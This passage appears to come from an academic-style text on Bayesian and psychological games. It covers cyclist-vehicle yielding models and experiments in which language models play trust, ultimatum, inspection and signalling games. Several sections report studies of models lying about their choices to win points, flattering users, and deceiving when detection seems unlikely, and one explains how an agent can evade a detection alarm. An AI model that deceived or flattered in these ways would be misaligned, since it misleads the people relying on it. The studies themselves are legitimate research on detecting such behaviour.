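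### A cyclist who recognises the car

In the 2018 paper, nature draws the vehicle's type, and then the cyclist and the vehicle move simultaneously. The paper first describes a cyclist who must rely on a prior, but its solution assumes that she can tell a self-driving car by its appearance. The game therefore splits into two games in which both players know the type, and p only determines how often each is played.

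A self-driving car does better by stopping than by going, whatever the cyclist does, so she cycles. With a human driver there are three equilibria: the cyclist yields and the driver goes, she cycles and the driver stops, or both choose at random. In this last, mixed equilibrium, she cycles with probability 14/221 (about 6.3%) and the driver goes with probability 7/261 (about 2.7%), so they collide in about 0.17% of encounters.

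The order of moves matters. If a human driver saw the cyclist ride out before choosing, he would stop, since stopping gives him 7 and hitting her gives him −200. She would foresee this and always cycle.

Michieli and Badia simulated a million encounters using the mixed equilibrium and found that collisions fall as the share of self-driving cars rises. They found more collisions at low speeds, where cyclists take more risks, but more deaths at high speeds. The fall in collisions follows from the assumption that cyclists recognise self-driving cars. In the model, these cars never hit anyone, so the collision risk is 0.17% times the share of human drivers.

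Cyclists who know that a car will stop can also keep it waiting indefinitely. Michieli and Badia propose a fine of 15 for crossing without priority, and in their revised table the cyclist yields and the self-driving car goes. But the revision also changes other payoffs. In the original table, the fine alone would cut the cyclist's payoff for crossing in front of a stopping car from 20 to 5, still more than the 3 for yielding. The fine would have to exceed 17 to change the cyclist's choice.

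### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

Bjørnskau, Aasvik and colleagues (2023), in *"Game over" for autonomous shuttles in mixed traffic?*, tested this prediction by surveying pedestrians and cyclists on the routes of self-driving shuttles in two Norwegian towns. In Oslo, the share of cyclists who said they never yielded to the shuttle rose from 3% in June 2019 to 30% in September. But the June sample had only 32 cyclists, and most cyclists still said that people should give way to the shuttle. In Kongsberg, the researchers found no significant change among cyclists and no sign that pedestrians were yielding less.

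They suggest that people may not have been sure the shuttle would stop. Between 15% and 25% of respondents said they were unsure, and video from Oslo showed that the shuttle often failed to yield when it should have. The payoffs in the 2018 game make this explanation plausible, because even a small doubt is enough to make yielding the cyclist's better choice. If she thinks a self-driving car will go with probability g, yielding is worth 3 + 2g to her and cycling is worth 20 − 520g, so she should yield if g is above 17/522, or about 3.3%.

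A designer could create that doubt deliberately. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) programmed a real vehicle to yield only some of the time, with probabilities taken from the equilibrium of a game in which both sides lose time by yielding. They had 27 pedestrians cross its path 20 times each. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations. Their behaviour fitted a model in which a collision is only as bad for a pedestrian as three seconds of delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people may have been avoiding an intrusion on their personal space as well as a collision. The result is weak evidence about traffic at normal speeds, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and three participants admitted to testing the safety operator, who could stop it.

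### One action for both kinds of driver

Kwiatkowska and colleagues object that cyclists cannot always tell a self-driving car from one with a human driver. Before adding psychological payoffs, they combine the two halves of the table into one by weighting the payoffs by p and 1 − p. Leaving out walking, the result is:

| | Vehicle goes | Vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyclist yields** | 8 − 3p, 15 − 8p | 6 − 3p, 1 + 9p |
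| **Cyclist cycles** | −500, −200 − 100p | 20, 7 + 8p |

This hides the type from the vehicle as well as the cyclist, so the vehicle has to choose one action for both types. If the cyclist yields, going is at least as good for the vehicle as stopping when 15 − 8p ≥ 1 + 9p, which means p ≤ 14/17, or about 0.82. Up to that share, there is an equilibrium in which the cyclist yields and the vehicle goes. There is also an equilibrium for every p in which the cyclist cycles and the vehicle stops, and above 14/17 it is the only one.

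The table would suit an authority that sets one rule for all vehicles and cares about their average payoff, but it is a poor model of an individual vehicle on the road. In the outcome where the cyclist yields and the vehicle goes, self-driving cars also go, although each would do better by stopping.

### A vehicle that knows its own type

In a Bayesian game of the kind Harsanyi introduced, the vehicle knows its own type and the cyclist knows only p. Neither paper solves this version, but the solution follows from the 2018 payoffs. A self-driving car always stops. A human driver goes if he expects the cyclist to yield, because going then gives him a payoff of 15 instead of 1.

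Suppose she does yield. Her expected payoff is 3p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 5p. If she cycled instead, she would get 20 from each self-driving car and −500 from each human driver, for an average of 520p − 500. Yielding is at least as good when 8 − 5p ≥ 520p − 500, so this equilibrium survives up to

p = 508/525, or about 0.97.

Letting the vehicle know its own type therefore raises the limit from 82% to 97%. It also changes which player breaks the equilibrium. In the combined table, the vehicle stops going once self-driving cars are common enough. In the Bayesian game, human drivers would keep going, but the cyclist starts cycling once human drivers are rare enough to make it worth the risk.

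Yielding is an inefficient equilibrium when most cars are self-driving. At p = 0.9, the cyclist and the car both wait in nine encounters out of ten, and her expected payoff is 3.5. In another equilibrium, she always cycles, every vehicle stops, and her payoff is 20.

### Nature as a player

The psychological version has three players: the cyclist, the vehicle and nature, which picks "autonomous" or "human" and receives a payoff of 0 either way. All three move at the same time, so the vehicle again doesn't know its own type. The vehicle's payoffs are unchanged, apart from the misprinted entry. Kwiatkowska and colleagues multiply each of the cyclist's payoffs by the probability she gave to the type of vehicle she meets.

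This counts the probability twice, because an expected payoff already weights each type by its probability. Suppose p = 0.8. A collision while cycling now lowers the cyclist's payoff by 400 if the car is self-driving and by 100 if a human is driving, although the injury is the same. When she averages over the two types, she weights their payoffs by 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.2² = 0.04. The ratio is 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, so she chooses like an ordinary cyclist who thinks that 94% of cars are self-driving.

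A second problem is that the solver treats p, the share of self-driving cars, as an unknown. That share depends on what people buy and which services operate, so a model of one encounter should take it as given. Nature is indifferent, so nothing in the game determines p. Psychological equilibrium requires the cyclist's expectation to match p, but it can match any value. The cyclist yielding and the vehicle going is an equilibrium for every p from 0 to 14/17.

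Kwiatkowska and colleagues nevertheless report two new equilibria at exactly p = 14/17. The cyclist yields in both, while the vehicle always goes in one and stops with a probability of about 0.97 in the other.

Both pairs of strategies are already equilibria of the combined table at that value of p. If the cyclist yields, the vehicle gets 143/17, or about 8.4, from either action, so any mix of the two is equally good for it. Yielding is best for the cyclist if the vehicle goes with a probability of at least (14 + 3p)/522, which is 3.16%. Every probability from 3.16% to 100% therefore gives an equilibrium. In the psychological version the range starts at 3.23%, and the two reported equilibria are its ends. They are not in the 2018 game, where the cyclist recognises the car, but the psychological payoffs did not create them.

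The value 14/17 probably comes from the solver's search for the highest total payoff within each support. When nature and the vehicle both mix, that search ends at p = 14/17 in two cases, one with the vehicle almost certain to go and the other with it stopping about 97% of the time. The paper states that cyclists yield when about 82% of the fleet is self-driving. This is correct for one equilibrium, but cyclists may just as well yield at 10% or 50%, and cycling is also an equilibrium at 82%.

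If p is fixed in advance, the multiplier has almost no effect on this game. The limit of 14/17 comes from the vehicle's payoffs, which the multiplier does not change. Only the mixed equilibrium changes, and only slightly. At p = 0.8, for example, the vehicle goes with probability 3.22% instead of 3.14%. The effect would be larger if the vehicle knew its own type. Yielding would then remain an equilibrium only up to a share of about 85%, instead of 97%, because the cyclist would give too little weight to human drivers.

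Kwiatkowska and colleagues defend their version on the grounds that it lets the cyclist's behaviour depend on what she believes about the vehicle. Their criticism of the 2018 assumption is fair, and the example shows that their tool accepts payoffs containing such beliefs. But the ordinary Bayesian game also lets her behaviour depend on that belief, without changing her payoffs. A psychological payoff would add something if, for instance, the cyclist resented a car that kept going when she had expected it to stop. That expectation is about an action, so the prior does not supply it.

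Nature may be a player for a practical reason. In the multi-round games that the tool solves, players see the current state, so a state that recorded the vehicle's type would reveal it to the cyclist. A modeller could avoid this by fixing p as a number and making the self-driving car and the human driver separate players, each with its own actions and payoffs. The cyclist's payoff would be the average of the payoffs against each, weighted by p and 1 − p. This model would be equivalent to the Bayesian game, and the tool could solve it.

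### Collisions

None of the pure equilibria involves a collision, because at least one side always gives way. Only the mixed equilibria do, and their risk depends heavily on who knows the type. These figures are calculated from the 2018 payoffs:

| Share of self-driving cars | Both know the type | Neither knows the type | Only the vehicle knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.170% | 0.170% | 0.170% |
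| 50% | 0.085% | 0.061% | 0.188% |
| 80% | 0.034% | 0.004% | 0.199% |
| 90% | 0.017% | no mixed equilibrium | 0.203% |
| 97% | 0.005% | no mixed equilibrium | no mixed equilibrium |

When only the cyclist doesn't know whether the car is self-driving, the risk rises slightly with the share of self-driving cars, until the mixed equilibrium disappears just below 97%. The cyclist still cycles 6.3% of the time, but the remaining human drivers go more often, in 2.7% of encounters when all drivers are human and in 32% when only a tenth are. This follows from the indifference condition, because as human drivers become rarer, each must go more often for the cyclist to remain indifferent about whether to cycle.

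Real drivers have no reason to adjust their behaviour so precisely, so a designer should not treat these percentages as forecasts. The danger could be much greater if the cyclist and human drivers expected different equilibria. At a share of 90%, the combined table has only one equilibrium, in which the cyclist cycles and the vehicle stops. If she relied on this while human drivers still expected her to yield, she would be hit in 10% of crossings.

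Human drivers also make mistakes. Suppose they fail to stop in 10% of encounters whatever the cyclist does, while self-driving cars always stop. A cyclist who cannot tell them apart does best to yield until the share of self-driving cars reaches about 69%. Above that share she does best to cycle, and the chance of a collision jumps from 0 to about 3% per crossing. It falls to 1% when 90% of cars are self-driving and reaches 0 only when all of them are. A cyclist who could tell them apart would cycle in front of self-driving cars and yield to human drivers, and with these payoffs she would never be hit. This is an argument for making self-driving cars easy to identify, although they would then have to wait for every cyclist.

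Human drivers also differ from one another. In *Cyclists' interactions with professional and non-professional drivers*, Mohammadi, Kalantari and colleagues found from recordings of real traffic that professional drivers were less likely than non-professional drivers to yield to cyclists. A more realistic Bayesian game would treat professional drivers as a separate type, and a designer could estimate the prior probability of meeting one by counting vehicles.

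## Language models as players

Developers train a language model to continue text and then to give answers that people rate highly. This training doesn't settle which payoffs, if any, the model's choices in a game would maximise, so modellers can't write them down as they could for a bidder or a cyclist. Researchers have therefore had language models play games and tried to infer the payoffs from their choices.

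Suppose a language model takes Bob's place in the trust game, where sharing gives both players 10 and keeping the money gives him 14 and Ann nothing. A researcher might make three different claims about it:

1. The model states sensible beliefs about other players, for example that Ann probably expects it to share.
2. Its actions fit its beliefs. In Ann's place, for example, it trusts Bob only if it gives sharing a probability of at least 1/2.
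3. Its choices respond to what Ann expects of it, even if everybody's money stays the same.

A Bayesian game can describe a model only if the model's actions fit its beliefs, because a Bayes-Nash equilibrium consists of best replies to beliefs. A psychological game also requires payoffs that depend on beliefs, and the only evidence of these would be choices that change with Ann's expectations while the outcomes stay fixed. None of the experiments described here tests for such choices.

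### One offer, three explanations

Suppose a model in an ultimatum game has 10 to divide and chooses an even split over offering the responder 1 and keeping 9. The choice may be due to its beliefs about the responder. A model that maximises its own money offers the even split if it assigns a probability above 4/9 to the responder rejecting the greedy offer, since that offer is then worth less than 5 on average. The model may instead have payoffs that depend on more than its own money. If it loses β for each unit by which it is ahead, the even split gives it a higher payoff when β is above 1/2, even if it assigns zero probability to rejection. It may also be imitating people. Reports of ultimatum games often describe fair offers, and a model trained on such text can repeat the usual answer without weighing any payoffs.

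The offer alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but changing the game can help. If the researcher tells the model that the responder is a program that accepts every offer, a model that shared only to avoid rejection should now offer very little, while one that shared to avoid being ahead should not. Imitation is harder to rule out. The researcher can rename the actions and use odd amounts so that no familiar answer fits, but the model may still recognise the game. It may also recognise that it is in an experiment, which can change its behaviour, as in the tests of the coding assistant. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter, because its answer may also imitate how people explain such offers.

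### Greedy, fair and selfless agents

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 ultimatum games over $10, 450 with each of six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. The paper calls these "prosocial beliefs" but uses the term interchangeably with personality, and in a game-theoretic model they would belong in the payoffs. Some agents answered directly, some reasoned step by step, and others first considered their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other agent's, or both.

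Two fair agents always reached a deal. Agents almost always picked a strategy that suited their assigned character, but greedy and selfless agents were less extreme than Yadav and colleagues expected. The researchers had estimated from earlier literature that a greedy proposer, for example, would claim at least 70% of the money and a selfless one at most 30%. They suspect that training on human preferences tempers extreme behaviour. No human players received the same instructions.

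The paper's results are better evidence that models can play an assigned role than that thinking about the other player changes how they play, although its main conclusion is that reasoning about mental states brings the agents closer to human norms. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a method that allows for dependence between games, the effects of the assigned character largely held up, but most effects of the reasoning method did not. An October 2026 revision also corrects an analysis that had included combinations of character and strategy that never occurred. In the corrected results, agents came closer to human norms in nearly every case when they acted in character.

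It also reveals little about reciprocity. A rejection leads to another round, up to a limit of five, so a responder who refuses $1 in the first round may be bargaining for more.

### Stories and moving opponents

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe theory of mind, and they often test it with short stories. In a typical story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader is asked where Sally will look. Language models often do as well as people on such tests. But *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models failed after simple modifications, and the argument that a model can pass by using shallow rules of thumb. A story also can't test adaptation, because its characters don't react to the reader's answer. In a game, a partner reacts to every move,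 so the player has to keep revising its predictions.

Sohail and colleagues tested 251 people and 2,099 model agents in repeated games. In the inspection game, an employee works or shirks and an employer inspects or doesn't. The employee scores more by shirking when the employer doesn't inspect and by working when the employer does, so it helps to predict the employer's move. Each participant played 150 rounds as the employee against an algorithm that anticipated how employees adapt. The researchers prompted some of the model agents to predict the employer's move before choosing their own.

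| Employee | Average payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Share of rounds in which the employee worked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.545 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 0.556 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 1% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 0.502 | 40% |

Without the extra prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked almost every time, which makes an employee easy to catch. Predicting first raised their payoffs a great deal, but this doesn't show that they had learned to predict the employer's choices. GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, DeepSeek no better, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, worse, yet all three earned more than before. Groups that switched actions more often also tended to earn more, so much of the improvement may have come from becoming less predictable. The match between the models' predictions and actions isn't independent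 evidence either, because the paper says that the prediction determines the action in this condition.

GPT-5 did about as well as people without the extra prompt. Sohail and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the choices, and the best fit for both people and GPT-5 was a model in which the employee anticipates how its moves influence the employer. For GPT-5, this model predicted a change of action in 43% of rounds, but GPT-5 changed in 53%.

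The researchers then had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms that reasoned to different depths. They replaced the names of the moves with letters because models have biases in the familiar version. Against deeper opponents, people did slightly worse and DeepSeek did much worse, but GPT-5 did better, and it outscored people against every opponent. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one step further than each algorithm, while people reliably did so only against the simplest.

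The comparison with people is slightly uneven because the human players had three seconds per move in rock-paper-scissors and met all three opponents in turn, whereas each model agent met only one. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a model's actions can fit changing beliefs about an opponent. It is not evidence of belief-dependent payoffs, because the points for each outcome never changed and second-order beliefs mattered only for predicting the next move.

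### Messages that misreport a choice

A player can also try to change what the other player believes. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) gave 18 models this opportunity without asking them to deceive anyone. In the main condition, the models played matching pennies. The model chose A or B and sent a free-form message before the other player chose. The model won 20 points if the two choices matched. A model that had chosen A could therefore gain by claiming to have chosen B, if the other player believed it and tried to avoid a match.

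Each model played 144 times in each condition. All 18 models misreported their choice in at least some conditions, and 11 did so significantly more often in matching pennies than in a game where every payoff was zero. When the other player chose before receiving the message, so that a lie could not affect the result, 11 models lied significantly less often.

The most deceptive models lied about half the time in matching pennies. Game theory predicts this rate against a listener who expects lies, because at any other rate the message would give the listener useful information. But a model that chose its message by coin toss would also be wrong half the time. Changes in the rate across conditions are more informative, since a coin toss would produce the same rate in every condition.

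An ordinary game can explain these changes, because a player who cares only about points lies when a lie can change the other player's action. A model that gained something from the other player's false belief itself would have a reason to lie even after the other player had chosen. The fall in lying therefore suggests that the models' lies mostly served to win points, although Taylor and Bergen make no claims about what happens inside the models.

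Honesty is harder to interpret. A model may tell the truth in matching pennies because lying lowers its utility, because it fails to identify the advantage of lying, or because its developers trained it to be honest. Adding the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" significantly reduced lying in eight models. It eliminated lying in GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3 70B kept lying at a fairly high rate. The reduction could reflect either a change in payoffs or obedience to a hint, and the results don't distinguish between them.

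Lying was also common in stag hunt, where both players do best if both choose A, but B is the safe choice. According to the paper's results, four models lied significantly more in matching pennies than in stag hunt, though its discussion mentions only one. In stag hunt, models announced A and chose B in 244 trials, and announced B and chose A in 66. Taylor and Bergen suggest that models were encouraging cooperation while protecting themselves by not relying on it. They also consider another explanation, that the models handled the payoff numbers badly.

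Models that scored higher on two reasoning benchmarks tended to increase their lying more when lying benefited them. Four of the six correlations were significant, all between 0.5 and 0.6, but the sample was only 17 models. Most of those models, such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, are also far less capable than late-2026 systems.

### Wrong internal models

An agent can choose the best action given its beliefs and still cause harm if those beliefs are wrong. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this to explain why unsafe behaviour can survive training. Their agent can represent only certain descriptions of the world. It picks the one that best fits the data its own actions produce, then takes the action that looks best under that description. If the resulting data support the same description, the agent has no reason to change.

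For example, suppose users reward honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time, but the agent assumes that the two rates must add up to 100%. If it starts by flattering, it sees a reward rate of 60%, infers that honesty would earn 40%, and keeps flattering. If it starts with honesty, it sees 80% and stays honest. If the true rates are instead 40% for honesty and 30% for flattery, the agent keeps switching between the two. When honesty earns 40%, it infers that flattery would earn 60%, and when flattery earns 30%, it infers that honesty would earn 70%.

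Xu and colleagues tested this on models from six families, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. As predicted, the models were consistently honest when users rewarded honesty more than half the time and flattery less than half, and they switched between the two most often when both rewards were rare. But a much simpler rule, repeating whatever just earned a reward and changing after a failure, predicts the same pattern, including constant switching when rewards are rare. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models had this particular mistaken picture of the world.

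A second experiment concerned deception. The payoff was 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for detected deception, so deceiving has the higher expected payoff when the chance of detection is below 0.45. The researchers used the prompt to give the models different ranges of belief about this chance: 0 to 0.1 for overconfident models, 0.9 to 1 for pessimistic ones and 0.1 to 0.6 for conflicted ones. The overconfident models deceived nearly every time, even as detection became almost certain. The pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. The conflicted ones deceived less as the risk rose, but often still did so when it was above 0.45.

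If the true chance of detection is 0.8, for instance, deception loses 60 on average. An agent whose prior gives zero probability to any chance above 0.1 will still value deception at 80 or more, however much evidence it sees, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

The experiment shows that models will follow an instruction about what to believe even as evidence against that belief mounts. It doesn't show that models have limits on what they will believe when nobody imposes them. The experiment also has no second player, so the only belief involved is about a fixed chance of detection.

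The size of the penalty affects whether an agent deceives in Xu and colleagues' model, although they conclude that the range of possible beliefs governs deception, rather than the penalty. If the penalty for detection were 1,000 instead of 100, an agent that put the probability of detection at 0.1 would expect a payoff of −10 from deception and choose honesty. A designer who can't change what an agent can believe could therefore still discourage deception by raising the penalty.

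### An experiment on expectations

To test whether a model's payoffs depend on beliefs, researchers would have to vary what Ann expects and keep the money the same. They could do this in the trust game, with the model playing Bob. Before the model chooses, the prompt gives the probability that Ann assigned to Bob sharing. As in the human experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues, Ann should not have known that Bob would see her answer. Opting out should pay her only 2, so that trusting Bob makes sense even if she thinks there is a 30% chance he will share.

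The researchers should vary what Bob gets from keeping the money as well as Ann's answer, because a model might have learned from human text that people share when somebody is counting on them. Under the formula for guilt, keeping an amount K is worth K − 10θτ to Bob, where θ is his sensitivity to guilt and τ is Ann's answer, while sharing is worth 10. The table compares four possible players.

| Player | K = 12, Ann expects 30% | K = 14, Ann expects 30% | K = 14, Ann expects 70% | K = 18, Ann expects 70% |
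|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its own money | keeps | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Loses 0.35 for each unit it is ahead | shares | shares | shares | keeps |
| Feels guilt, with θ = 1 | shares | keeps | shares | keeps |
| Shares whenever Ann is confident | keeps | keeps | shares | shares |

The two middle columns are enough to show whether Ann's expectation matters, but the last two rows are identical in those columns. The outer columns are needed to distinguish guilt, which a player weighs against money, from a fixed habit of responding to a confident partner.

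The experiment would need a control in which the prompt attributes the 30% or 70% to a stranger in another pair, to check that the model isn't simply reacting to a large number. The prompt should also make clear that the game ends after this choice. Otherwise, a selfish model might share to avoid retaliation from a disappointed Ann. The prompt must not include instructions to be fair or guilt-prone, since the aim is to find out how the model behaves without them.

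Taylor and Bergen calculated that 138 runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a small to medium effect, here a rise in sharing from 50% to about 65%. But Sohail and colleagues found very little variation between agents that used the same model and prompt, so repeated runs can't be treated like separate people. A hundred runs give a good estimate for one model with one prompt but almost no information about other models.

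A model could still produce the guilt row by imitating guilty people well. A psychological game would then predict its choices correctly in games like those tested, but might not in unfamiliar ones. It would be just as useful to find that sharing never varied with Ann's answer, because a modeller could then leave her expectations out of the payoffs.

### What people expect of a model

If Ann is a person, her expectations may depend on whether she thinks Bob is a person or a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a test of this with 72 students in April 2024. In groups of three, each player picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average won £3. Players who expect others to choose at random, with an average of 50, should pick about 33. Those who expect others to pick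 33 should pick about 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Half of them chose a lower number against the models, 18 points lower on average. The difference came mainly from choices of exactly 0 and from the students who reasoned best in other tasks, about a sixth of the group. Students who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

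Both models chose 50. The students who expected the models to reason perfectly were wrong, but this didn't hurt their results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. If a student picks 0, for instance, the target is about 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50.

Every student played against the models after playing against people, so practice may explain part of the difference. The models have changed since 2024, and people's expectations may have too. Even so, the result suggests that a model in Bob's place in the trust game could easily get Ann's expectations wrong if it estimated them from studies of people playing each other.

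### Reasoning to a fixed depth

The numbers 33 and 22 come from players who stop reasoning after one or two steps. Computer scientists have a general model for such players, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP), which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. Each agent has a type in Harsanyi's sense and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The simplest agents react to what happens without modelling anybody, and agents at each higher level assume their opponents are one level below them. Because the levels end at the simplest agents, the hierarchy of beliefs is finite and a program can compute with it.

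The drawback is that an agent can't represent an opponent who reasons more deeply than it does. Such an opponent has a complete model of the agent, so to represent the opponent, the agent would have to model itself from the outside. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) shows how a deeper reasoner can exploit this in a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of 1 unit, in steps of 0.1, and the receiver accepts or rejects the offer.

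The receiver thinks that the sender either makes random offers or is a simple bargainer, who starts near 0 and raises the offer after each rejection. The receiver should reject low offers from a bargainer but accept every offer from a random sender, because rejecting random offers does not affect later ones. A sender who can simulate this reasoning opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargainer would hardly ever make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random, and the sender then cuts them sharply.

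Bayes' rule doesn't correct the receiver's belief that the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any particular sequence of offers. In the simulations, the receiver held this belief for all 12 rounds, while the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

Alon and colleagues add an alarm that doesn't require the receiver to understand the trick. It uses two tests to compare the sender's behaviour with simulated behaviour from each type of sender the receiver knows. The first checks whether the receiver's total earnings are in the expected range. A random sender pays 6 on average over 12 rounds. A sender who offers 0.6 once and 0.1 eleven times pays 1.7, and a random sender would pay that little only about once in 60,000 games. The second test compresses the list of offers with gzip, a file-compression program. A list that repeats the same offer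 shrinks far more than a random one.

If the behaviour matches no known type, the receiver stops using its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it rejects every further offer. This costs the receiver money too, but a deeper reasoner can foresee the rejections and has reason to avoid triggering them. In a zero-sum game, the receiver chooses the action that best limits its worst possible result.

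In the simulations, the alarm narrowed the gap in earnings. Senders still posed as random, but they had to vary their offers and pay more in total. A sender who would not give up more than half of each unit complied only when the alarm was set loosely. The protection was incomplete because a sender who knows how the alarm works can take as much as the tests allow.

A strict alarm also goes off when the sender really is random, so the receiver refuses offers it should have accepted. The receiver can adjust the settings to reduce false alarms against types it knows, but it can't measure how many deceivers it will miss, because it has no model of them.

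Alon and colleagues tested simulated agents with stated reasoning depths and a short list of known types. Anyone trying to protect a person or program dealing with a language model would first have to specify what normal behaviour looks like, and most negotiations have no such list of types.

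## Whether each kind of game can be rewritten as the other

In a Bayesian game, payoffs can depend on a player's type, and a type determines what that player believes. A modeller can therefore write a psychological game as a Bayesian game by letting payoffs depend on types, provided the relevant beliefs are about facts. Surprise and guilt involve beliefs about actions, so the modeller must also add something to the types to model them this way.

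### From types to hierarchies and back

Suppose Ann doesn't know whether Bob still drinks coffee. If she is confident, she puts the probability that he does at 0.9, and if she is doubtful, she puts it at 0.5. If Bob still drinks coffee, he thinks Ann is confident with probability 0.7, and if he has given it up, with probability 0.2. These four numbers determine every level of both players' belief hierarchies. For example, a confident Ann expects Bob to assign, on average, a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65 to her being confident.

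But the modeller chose these four types, and a real player might have beliefs that none of them has. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in 1985, and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1993, solved this by starting from the hierarchies and constructing the types from them. *Data as Commodity* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. List the possible facts, such as whether Bob drinks coffee.
2. Define a first-order belief as a probability distribution over the facts.
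3. Define a second-order belief as a distribution over combinations of a fact and the other players' first-order beliefs, and continue upwards in the same way.
4. Keep only the coherent hierarchies in which players also consider only coherent hierarchies possible for the others.

The result is the universal type space. Each type in it corresponds to a probability distribution over the facts and the other players' types, as in the coffee example. "Universal" means that every other type space of the same kind fits into it in exactly one way, as *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (2008) explains. Some type expresses each coherent hierarchy, so Harsanyi's shortcut loses nothing. The early proofs needed topological assumptions, which are assumptions about when two beliefs are close together. Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved in 1998 that a universal space exists even without these assumptions,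 but this does not establish that the space contains every hierarchy.

The universal type space covers everything players might believe, but its equilibria do not cover everything they might do. Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, point out that a modeller's list of types can contain two with the same hierarchy of beliefs. If those two types act differently in an equilibrium, no equilibrium of the universal type space reproduces it.

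### Beliefs about facts and beliefs about actions

Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, give an example of a belief-dependent payoff that an ordinary Bayesian game can express. A teacher asks a student a yes-or-no question, and the student has no idea of the answer. A right answer is worth 5 to him and passing is worth −2. A wrong answer is worth −5 if his classmate doesn't know the answer either, but −15 if she does, because that is more embarrassing. If he is sure that she doesn't know, guessing is worth 0 on average, so he guesses. If he is sure that she knows, guessing is worth −5 on average, so he passes. A Bayesian game can express this because the classmate's belief is about the right answer, which is fixed before anyone acts.

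In the earlier flowers game, Bob gets 0 from bringing nothing and 1 − 2q from bringing flowers, where q is the probability he thinks Ann assigns to his bringing flowers. An ordinary Bayesian game can't supply q, because its types contain beliefs about facts and other players' types but not about actions.

Making Bob's action part of his type, so that one type brings flowers and another brings nothing, would make Ann's beliefs about his type include beliefs about his action. It would also prevent a modeller from testing for equilibrium, because that requires checking whether each type would gain by acting differently, and a type defined by its action can't act differently.

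### Intended and actual actions

Bjorndahl and colleagues solve this by giving each type two actions. The intended action is tied to the type, so other players can have beliefs about it. The actual action is a free choice. A player's payoff is

uᵢ(a, ω, α),

where a is the actual actions, ω is the state of the world, which settles the facts and everyone's type, and α lists what every type intends. Once the modeller fixes α, the result is an ordinary Bayesian game. A plan β is an equilibrium if it is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone intends to follow β. In equilibrium, players therefore do what they intended, but a player who considers deviating changes only the actual action. This has the same effect as holding beliefs fixed in a psychological game.

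The distinction also matters for a single person's plans. In the 2020 journal version of *Bayesian Games with Intentions*, Bjorndahl and colleagues use it to reproduce a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare what they get with what they expected. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 1 to a shopper and costs 1.2. To her ordinary payoff, we add any gain relative to her plan and subtract twice any loss. If she intended to buy, buying is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Leaving without the shoes is worth 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, because she keeps 1.2 in money she expected to spend but loses shoes worth 1, which counts double, so she buys. If she intended not to buy, leaving is worth 0 and buying is worth −0.2 − 2.4 + 1 = −1.6, so she leaves. With these weights, both plans are equilibria at any price from 2/3 to 1.5.

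To translate a psychological game, the modeller starts with a type's probabilities for the other players' types. Together with the intentions, these give a first-order belief about what the others will do. The other types have such beliefs too, which gives the second-order belief, and so on. If φᵢ(tᵢ, α) is the resulting hierarchy and vᵢ is the original psychological payoff, the new payoff is

uᵢ(σ, ω, α) = vᵢ(φᵢ(tᵢ, α), σ),

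where σ is the strategies that the players actually use. The 2016 paper notes that this turns every static psychological game into a Bayesian game with intentions.

### The flowers in translation

Suppose Bob has two types, x and x′, which differ only in what they intend. Type x intends to bring flowers with probability f, and x′ with probability f′. If Ann always knows which type she is facing, and Bob knows this, flowers are worth 1 − 2f to x and 1 − 2f′ to x′. If f were above 1/2, x would do better by bringing nothing, and if it were below 1/2, x would do better by always bringing flowers. The same is true of x′, so the only equilibrium is f = f′ = 1/2, which matches the psychological equilibrium.

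Now suppose, as in an example by Bjorndahl and colleagues, that each type of Bob is certain that Ann takes him for the other type. Flowers are then worth 1 − 2f′ to x and 1 − 2f to x′, and there are three equilibria:

| f | f′ | Value of flowers to x | Value of flowers to x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

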